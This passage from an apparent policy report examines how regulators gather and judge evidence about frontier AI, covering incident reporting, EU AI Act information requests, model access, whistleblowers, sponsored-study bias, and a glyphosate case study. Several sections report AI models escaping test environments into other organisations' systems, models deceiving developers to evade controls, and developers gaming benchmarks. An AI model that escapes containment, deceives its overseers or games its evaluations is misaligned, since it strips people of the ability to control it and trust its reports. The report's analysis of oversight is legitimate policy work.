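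Reynolds has a point about leverage. Britain can make testing a condition of sale, but it cannot make an American company sell there, and a developer might launch later in Britain than elsewhere. But the September dispute showed that the voluntary system does not secure access either. Under a British statute, the companies would at least have had a legal duty to weigh against the White House's request.

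### Incident reports

An incident report can alert a regulator to a problem that no test has revealed. Reports are especially valuable for catastrophic risks, because near misses may be the only events to study. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if anyone faces an imminent risk of death or injury. The report must include the date and nature of the incident and indicate whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). State officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain it under California's public records law.

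A few sentences can satisfy these requirements. The definition of an incident matters even more. In SB 53 as enacted, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke out of a test environment and entered another company's computers without injuring anybody, its developer would have to decide whether the episode met the deception clause, and could reasonably conclude that it did not. Newsom's November recommendations would widen the reporting duty.

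The 15-day reporting deadline creates a further problem because it runs from discovery. A company with poor monitoring discovers less and so reports less. If one developer files ten reports in a year and another files none, the second may have safer models, or it may not be looking for incidents. A regulator can compare them only if it knows how much each company uses its models and how closely it monitors them.

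SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Britain has no mandatory reporting for frontier AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), what reporting requirements existed and whether he thought them adequate.

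### Formal requests for information

A formal request lets the regulator choose the questions. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

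The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, received extra questions about their duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative before the requests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he inferred that it now expected companies to have their paperwork ready. It expected them to have already checked whether the Act's rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk apply to them, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to comply.

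Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

That question had become urgent over the summer, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a report that Constantin attributes to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

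By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg formal proceedings might open that month or in January. OpenAI had disclosed its breach in July, so even a December opening would come about five months later. A developer may well have replaced the model involved by then.

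The companies can also argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the breaches, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. The Commission's case would be stronger if it could show that the models involved, or closely related ones, were already on sale in Europe, because the provider's duty to assess their risks would then clearly apply. If the exemption covers the tests, the AI Office could have trouble investigating some of the most informative events of the year.

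Even without a legal dispute, a company can answer a request correctly and reveal little. It may read each question narrowly. If asked for "all reports of unauthorised network access", for instance, it might leave out an engineer's chat messages on the grounds that they are not reports. Or it may send far more than the regulator can read. A regulator can request only information that exists, so a company that expects formal requests has another reason not to write down its doubts.

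### Access to the model

Testers with access to a model can look for facts that the company never recorded. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. Before it starts, the Office must consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. The Commission can then demand access to the model, and refusing can bring the same maximum fine as giving a false answer.

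The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for the access the Commission gets when it evaluates a company's AI. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so that a company cannot delay the tests by providing a slow connection. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and may match or exceed what the company's own employees have.

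| Type of access | What an evaluator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| API, the connection that customers' software uses | Send many prompts and study the answers | Which filters shaped an answer, and whether staff use a different version |
| Internal access | Try tools and versions that only employees have | How the model produces its answers |
| Weights | Run and retrain the model, for instance to find dangerous skills that it normally refuses to use | How well the company's monitoring works in practice |
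| Source code and hosting systems | Check how the company filters, monitors and isolates the model | What the model will do in an unfamiliar situation |
| The model's internal state while it runs | Inspect and change the calculations behind an answer | The meaning of much of what the evaluator sees, since researchers can interpret only part of it |

The Commission may also order a company to switch off logging that would record what its evaluators do. Such logs could reveal the exact tests, and the developer could then train its next model to pass them without making it any safer. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so switching them off creates a security risk. The regulation allows such an order only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

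The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts. It may recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary contracting procedures. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, as well as the expert's previous evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with any AI provider, including the company's rivals, over at least the preceding 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

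These are factors to consider, so a recent contract does not automatically exclude anyone. A strict ban might have left the Commission with few candidates, because many specialists have worked for or with developers. With this flexibility, the Commission may have to defend its choices, since the company can object to an expert. The Commission may end an appointment on that ground only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before appointing them.

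Outside experts may be essential because the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If six developers each released a major model every quarter, the unit would have 24 models a year to evaluate, as well as replies to its information requests to read, and could not examine every model in depth. By early December, the Commission had gone no further than requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not yet used its strongest power on either company.

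### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of a report and tell a regulator which document or model version to ask for. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. But many of the best-informed employees work in the United States, where the EU can do little to protect them from retaliation by their employers.

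SB 53 protects only some whistleblowers in California, where several leading AI developers are based. Jason Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. He later described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) how late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous result while making a model run faster may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, so the gap mainly affects people who want to report a danger that breaks no law. Many serious dangers from AI may break no law, because the technology is new and lightly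 regulated.

A committee of British MPs opened the inquiry behind *Guardrails for growth* on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and senior officials. Its report lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identifies in Britain.

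A whistleblower's account still needs checking. Employees may have seen only part of a project or left on bad terms. If a safety researcher says that managers ignored a warning, others may remember the conversation differently. The researcher's claim becomes much stronger if the regulator can obtain the test results that prompted the warning, so whistleblower channels work best alongside a power to demand documents.

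### Objections over cost, security and trade secrets

Companies object that disclosure takes up skilled staff's time, and that several governments may ask for similar material in different forms. Duplication is a real problem because three states and the EU run separate systems. Regulators could reduce it by agreeing on common templates, without asking for less evidence. SB 53 already exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties. Delaying a release for outside tests can cost a company far more than the paperwork.

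The objection about security is more serious. A government office that held copies of several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies and thieves, and a detailed public account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. These are reasons to control how evaluators work. For example, they can test a model on the company's own machines to avoid creating another copy. Regulators can also receive dangerous details privately while the public gets a summary, much as SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive passages from their public frameworks.

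Companies also fear that competitors will learn their methods, perhaps from an evaluator who later takes a job with a rival. EU law binds evaluators to professional secrecy even after their appointment ends, though a company might struggle to prove that a former evaluator had used what they learned. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to disclose evidence, but it also prevents independent scientists from checking how the regulator interprets it. If the regulator has misunderstood a test, the company may be the only outsider able to point out the mistake, and it has little reason to do so when the mistake favours it.

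## Judging a study that the company paid for

A regulator that has obtained a company's study still has to decide how far to believe it. Some studies are dishonest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning. But a company rarely needs to fake anything. Researchers make dozens of defensible choices as they plan, run and report a study, and a sponsor that influences a few of them can change what the study appears to show.

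### How a sponsor can tilt a result without fraud

A sponsor can first influence the evidence by choosing which questions to fund. Coca-Cola paid for research on the link between inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction". The findings may be true and important, but they draw attention away from sugar and cigarettes. Google, Facebook and Twitter have likewise funded or helped with studies of "nudges" that discourage users from sharing misinformation. Such studies treat users' behaviour, rather than the platform's design, as the problem.

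A study's results also depend on the comparison it uses. A new drug looks more effective when compared with a weak drug, or with too low a dose of a strong one, and its side effects look milder when the other drug's dose is too high. Oostrom (2024) found in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* that drug companies tend to choose weaker drugs for comparison.

Researchers must also decide what to measure and when. A study of Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checks found that engagement with misleading posts dropped meaningfully once a note appeared on them. But most of the sharing had already happened by then. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that counting all sharing, before and after the note, would have led to a very different conclusion.

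The analysis leaves more room for choice. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large, is below 5 percent. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers used a 10 percent threshold. In joint studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, researchers used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One of these studies found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 1.5 percent before the correction and 7.6 percent after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Such corrections are good practice, but applying a stricter standard to harms than to benefits creates bias.

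Companies can publish selectively. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper in which Facebook described an attempt that failed. Readers therefore can't tell whether Facebook tried other measures that failed before it banned the accounts.

A sponsor can shift the published research in its favour by funding only scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, even if those scientists work honestly and without interference.

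Hiding a company's role in writing a study is closer to deception than funding the study is. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published reports, edited by the marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn, which concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used industry documents and court testimony to show that the tobacco company had ghost-written them. The Tobacco Institute, a trade association, helped arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress. Monsanto's part in writing papers about the weedkiller glyphosate later raised similar concerns. A regulator that doesn't know who wrote a report may count the company's view twice, once as the company's and once as an independent expert's.

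### How large the funding effect is

The *funding effect* is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than independent studies of the same question do. Most measurements of it come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues used the same searches, which ended in 2015, so it added no newer evidence.

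The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual quality checks for random assignment and follow-up of patients, and better on *blinding*, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there was a bias the standard checks could not explain. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, was concerned that no standard tool treated sponsorship as a risk of bias.

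Companies might also get better results because they pay for trials of better drugs. Oostrom tested this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the data, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

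Most of this gap came from selective publication. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Quality checks may miss the problem because every published trial can be sound even when unfavourable ones go unpublished.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant effect of commercial funding overall. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the trial, the trials exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 12 percent on average. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes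 a larger project that has assembled 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data found an exaggeration of 10 percent.

These figures are more compatible with Cochrane's than they look, because they measure the size of the reported benefit, while Cochrane counted how often results were favourable. A small exaggeration can make many borderline results favourable. In some fields, there are few trials without company funding to use as a comparison. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no link between funding and effect size in recent cardiovascular trials, but companies had funded 88 percent of them.

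In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The ties predicted the conclusion even after Barnes and Bero accounted for each article's quality, topic, date and peer-review status. The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm.

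None of these averages can show whether a particular study is wrong. If all of Cochrane's 1.27 were bias, about one in five favourable sponsored results would be due to sponsorship, but the average doesn't identify which ones. Of the 31 industry-linked articles on passive smoking that the reviewers examined, two did not conclude that it was harmless. The averages also vary too much between industries for anyone to simply apply the figure for drugs to AI.

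AI regulators face a further difficulty because they mostly need evidence about harm, and Cochrane found only four papers that compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. Their combined ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made little difference or a large one, in either direction.

### Exclude, discount or accept on conditions

A regulator could refuse to consider company-funded studies. Some medical publishers and universities refuse tobacco-funded research because of the industry's record, although BMJ Group reports that most leading medical journals still have no such ban. In AI, exclusion would leave very little evidence, since developers run most tests of unreleased models. It could also disqualify many experts. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty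 had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. The regulator would also have to ignore any evidence of danger that a company produced.

Discounting keeps the study but gives it less weight. Oostrom argues that readers should discount sponsored results substantially and estimates that proper discounting would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10 percent. Choosing the discount is difficult. A regulator could take 12 percent off a measured benefit but has no obvious way to take 12 percent off a report that a model failed to build a weapon. A flat discount also treats careful and careless companies alike, so a developer gains nothing by opening its files.

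The third option is to accept the study if the company meets conditions that make it harder to bias. Nejstgaard and Laursen's results support this approach, since they found exaggeration where the funder could influence the trial, but not from funding alone. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* reports a similar pattern. The drug came out ahead in 81 percent of trials in which the funder controlled the data and publication, compared with 63.3 percent of the others. With only 82 trials, the difference could be due to chance.

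Four conditions deal with most of the problems described above:

- **A registered plan.** The company files its question, methods and measure of success before it sees any results, which makes it harder to change the analysis or hide the study.
- **Raw data.** Other researchers can then redo the analysis. When researchers obtained the data from a GlaxoSmithKline trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, they found that the drug was no better than a placebo on any outcome the plan had specified, and that the published article had played down serious harms.
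- **Inspection.** Officials check that the people and events in the data were real and that staff followed the plan.
- **Replication.** Someone with a different interest repeats the study. This is the only condition that can reveal a flaw in the method itself.

The regulator also needs to know what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of cholesterol-lowering statins. Only 20 of the 95 that disclosed industry funding explained the sponsor's role. Under the newer, stricter guidance in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a trial report should describe exactly what each funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

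### Why drug regulators accept trials run by the seller

Drug regulators rely on trials that the drug's maker designs and pays for, mainly because of the cost. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a median cost of $21.4 million for an industry-funded late-stage trial. According to Oostrom, industry funds about 70 percent of trials. If the government paid instead, taxpayers would pay for the many drugs that fail, while companies would keep the profits from those that succeed.

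The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes it workable to use company-funded studies as evidence by getting involved early and demanding far more than a journal would. It reviews the plan before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, and can stop the trial. When the company applies for approval, it has to submit its unfavourable trials along with the favourable ones. FDA statisticians can reanalyse the results for individual patients, and inspectors visit clinics to compare the clinics' records with the data the company submitted.

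In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA files on 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. As a result, almost all the trials that doctors could read about in journals looked successful, although the FDA had judged only about half of the 74 positive.

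The system still fails at times. Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, as McCaslin and colleagues recount. Outsiders also still depend on the regulator, because they can rarely see the data themselves. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the full plan was available for 359 of 409 industry-sponsored trials, but the data were available to others for only five.

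AI regulators lack several things that make this arrangement work. A drug remains the same molecule through years of trials, while a developer may change a model within weeks. There is no standard scale for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, as psychiatrists have for depression. Most importantly, the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but under the federal arrangements of late 2026, American officials can only ask AI developers for better evidence.

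### How AI evaluations can go wrong

Drug trials and tests for dangerous AI capabilities also differ in what the company hopes to find. A drug company wants to detect an effect, and sloppy work often makes that harder. An AI developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, which is more likely if the testing is careless.

A test's thoroughness depends on *elicitation*, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Testers may try many prompts, give the model software tools, give it more time or retrain it to stop refusing. A model that fails after an afternoon of simple prompts might succeed after two weeks of skilled work, and readers can't tell from a low score alone which kind of test the model took. Testers can also leave the model's safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around them.

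McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before drawing up STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer following it should report which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it elicited the capability and how many runs it conducted. The developer should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether it registered those conditions beforehand. A developer that hadn't registered them could see a score of 60 percent and then decide that the danger begins at 70. The report should also say how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

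The standard applies only to reporting, so a developer could follow it fully while describing a poor test. But the missing details matter. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed an existing biology test, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but a harder test also lowers scores, and outsiders can't compare the result with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

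Which version of the model is tested matters for the same reason. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have gamed a public benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, by submitting a specially tuned version instead of the one it released. Meta stood to gain from a high score because that test measured how good the model was, but a developer would gain from submitting a weaker version to a test of how dangerous a model is.

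Reporting is poor across the field. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside groups had both reported results, the outside groups supplied 16.6 percent of these details and the developers none. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold about half the time. Different test settings could explain much of that without any bias, but readers often can't check because so many details are missing. The figures cover many kinds of benchmarks, so they don't show how developers report danger tests specifically.

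Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. A researcher can rerun an ordinary image-recognition test, but a developer may say that a model poses little risk without providing a repeatable method. They rated the types of claim themselves, and they were writing to persuade a leading AI conference to change its rules. Their example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview still supports their argument. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, but important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings.

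Where details are too dangerous to publish, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting approved reviewers examine them in confidence. A company that refuses even this could still describe its result as background, but could not use it to claim that the model is below a danger threshold. Regulators could adopt the same rule. It is fairer than discounting all company-funded studies equally, because the company decides how much to reveal and the regulator limits the conclusion accordingly.

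### Evaluators who need permission

Hiring outside evaluators helps less if the company controls what they can publish. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies generally bind their own scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before publication. Outside evaluators may sign similar terms. It is reasonable for a contract to let the company remove trade secrets, but if the company can block entire reports, the public may see only the favourable ones. Even evaluators who are free to publish may hesitate to criticise a company whose permission they need to test the next model.

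University researchers can depend on companies in similar ways. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, describes academics who draw salaries from technology companies while publishing under their university's name. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Influence over academics came up in 10 of them as a way for industry to shape policy. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

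Disclosure statements miss many company ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It counted employment, funding and joint research within the journals' own disclosure periods. About half the papers had such a tie, but readers could have found one in only 20 percent of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. Editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published papers disclosed this.

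A tie in this study could be as slight as one joint paper with a company employee, and a tie doesn't make a finding wrong. But ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern fits the concern about who chooses the research question. A regulator that receives an academic study of AI should therefore ask its authors about money, joint work and access, rather than rely on the journal's disclosure statement.

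### What a passed test is worth

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how much test effort and selective publication can matter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models (20 percent) are dangerous, meaning that they have the capability the test is meant to detect. That 20 percent is not the probability of a catastrophe. If a safe model passes any test 95 percent of the time, 760 of the 800 safe models pass.

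A dangerous model passes a thorough test 10 percent of the time, so 20 of the 200 dangerous models pass. They make up about 2.6 percent of the 780 models that pass. On a weak test, a dangerous model passes half the time, so 100 dangerous models pass and make up about 12 percent of the 860 that do.

Next, suppose that each company runs the weak test three times, with independent results, and publishes one pass if it gets any. A dangerous model fails all three only one time in eight, so companies can publish a pass for 175 of the 200 dangerous models, as well as for nearly all the safe ones.

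| What the company does | Dangerous models that appear safe | Safe models that appear safe | Share of these that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one thorough test and publishes it | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Runs one weak test and publishes it | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| Runs three weak tests and publishes only a pass | 175 | 800 | 18% |
| Runs three weak tests, publishes all three, and all are passes | 25 | 686 | 3.5% |

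After seeing the selectively published pass, the regulator knows little more than it did at the start, when the chance that the model was dangerous was 20 percent. The pass would soon be worthless as evidence if the company hid more runs. If the company had to publish all its runs, three passes on the weak test would be almost as reassuring as one pass on the thorough test. When a company publishes one pass and conceals two failures, the chance that its model is dangerous is about 93 percent.

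This example's weak point is that it assumes the three runs are independent. If they all use the same poor prompts, a dangerous model that passes once will probably pass again. If the runs always agree, three passes provide no more evidence than one, and the figure goes back to 12 percent. A regulator should therefore prefer tests by different teams with different methods to many repeats of one test.

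Nobody knows the real values of these inputs, but regulators can learn something about the most important one, how often a dangerous model would pass. For instance, they can give the company's testers a model already known to have the capability and see whether the testers find it.

### Results against the company's interest

A company usually has no reason to invent a result that hurts it, so a regulator can often trust its unfavorable results more than its favorable ones. In the example above, 180 dangerous models and 40 safe ones would fail the thorough test, so a model with a published failure would have about an 82 percent chance of being dangerous. Selective publication weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure, because a company that hides results will normally hide the failures.

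It is harder to tell what is against an AI company's interest. A report that a model can find software flaws that experts missed is a warning, but it also advertises the model's skill. Hiscott mentions a cynical view that industry leaders stress or even exaggerate the risks so that regulators will see them as the only people able to solve the problem. A warning might also help an established developer by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

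A regulator can check what an admission cost the company. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, it gave up the sales a wider release would have brought, at least for a time. That makes its account more credible than a warning from a company that kept selling its model as usual, though scarcity can be good publicity too. The regulator can also test a claim directly, for example by having government testers check whether a model can break into a certain kind of network as the company says.

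Admissions and reassurances often appear in the same document. A developer may report that its model escaped a test environment and add that the escape did no lasting damage. The regulator can reasonably accept that the escape happened and ask for the logs to check the claim about damage.

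## Glyphosate: one dispute followed from study to Supreme Court

Glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup, is the most widely used pesticide in the world. So many people spray it or eat traces of it that even a small cancer risk could mean many cases. The dispute over that risk is unusually well documented because people with cancer sued Monsanto and obtained its internal emails.

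The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved Roundup in 1974 and has never required a cancer warning on the label. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In September 2016 the EPA judged it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessment. Hjelmaas notes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union share the EPA's view.

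### Why the two agencies disagreed

IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer, not the risk from actual exposure. The EPA also considers how much glyphosate people take in. IARC found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people and sufficient evidence that it does so in laboratory animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that harms cells. In *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, Kabat (2019) criticises IARC for counting evidence of harm even when it has little to do with real exposure.

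An estimate of risk depends on whose exposure the agency considers. The EPA concentrated on the general public, who mostly take in glyphosate as residues on food, but a worker with a leaking backpack sprayer may have the product soaking into their clothes for hours. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, argued that IARC's finding applies best to people with heavy exposure. He thought IARC would likely not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen if it had considered only the exposures the EPA did. According to FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*, the editors of the journal that published his paper considered both kinds of exposure relevant.

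The two agencies also looked at different substances. The EPA based its judgement mainly on tests of nearly pure glyphosate, while IARC gave heavy weight to tests of the finished products people spray. These products contain surfactants, which help glyphosate get into plants and can also help it get into human cells. In one experiment on human blood cells, a Roundup product damaged DNA at a fiftieth of the concentration needed with pure glyphosate. The EPA said it was still investigating the hypothesis that finished products are more toxic, and put the tests of those products in an appendix.

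Finally, the EPA relied much more than IARC on unpublished company studies. Benbrook counted the tests for genetic damage in both agencies' main tables and sorted them by whether pesticide companies had commissioned them or journals had published them. A test was positive if it found statistically significant damage at one or more doses.

| Substance and source of the tests | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
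|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate, company tests | 52 | 1 | 2% |
| Pure glyphosate, published tests | 52 | 35 | 67% |
| Finished products, company tests | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| Finished products, published tests | 65 | 49 | 75% |

Five published tests of AMPA, glyphosate's main breakdown product, were also positive. In total, 1 of 95 company tests and 89 of 122 published tests found damage.

The EPA cited all 95 company tests. IARC worked mostly from published research, and 83 of the 118 tests in its main tables (70 percent) were positive. The EPA cited 51 of those 118 tests but gave little weight to 24 that used finished products, which left 27.

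Some of the EPA's omissions are easy to defend because toxicologists usually give more weight to tests on mammals or their cells. The EPA cited 40 of IARC's 54 tests of that kind, but only 11 of the 64 on other organisms. Yet four reviews that Monsanto had commissioned cited 84 of the 118 tests between them, compared with the EPA's 51.

Benbrook has an interest in the dispute because he has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate since September 2016. He states that their lawyers had no part in the paper. His counts are easier to trust than his interpretation, because other researchers can check the counts against the agencies' reports.

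### What could explain the gap between the tests

The companies and the academics mostly ran different tests. More than half of the company tests (51 of 95) were for mutations in bacteria, and all 51 were negative. The EPA requires only one such test for a pesticide's active ingredient. Benbrook points out that these tests are cheap and that repeating them adds to the number of negative results, although several companies needed their own data to sell competing products. Academics ran only seven bacterial tests. They preferred tests that measure DNA damage directly, which made up 68 of the 122 published tests but only two of the company tests.

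Leaving out the bacterial tests barely changes the gap, since 1 of the remaining 44 company tests and 88 of the remaining 115 published ones were positive. The fairest comparison may be on a test that both groups ran many times, which looks for stray chromosome fragments in the cells of live mammals. On that test, 1 of 29 company results for glyphosate and its products was positive, against 9 of 19 published results. The choice of test therefore probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

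Company scientists sometimes saw damage and still classified the test as negative. They might argue that the dose was excessive, that the chemical had poisoned the cells in some other way, or that people would never take it in by that route. Any of these reasons can be sound, but Benbrook found that outsiders generally don't know how regulators decide whether to accept them.

Academic research can be skewed in the other direction, because a positive result is usually easier to publish. About 27 percent of the published tests were negative, but nobody knows how many negative tests academics left unpublished, or how many tests of either kind the companies never submitted. The share of positive tests in either group is therefore a poor estimate of how often glyphosate causes damage. An agency would learn more by having both groups run the same test on the same product, following a plan they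 agreed on beforehand.

### The ghostwritten reviews

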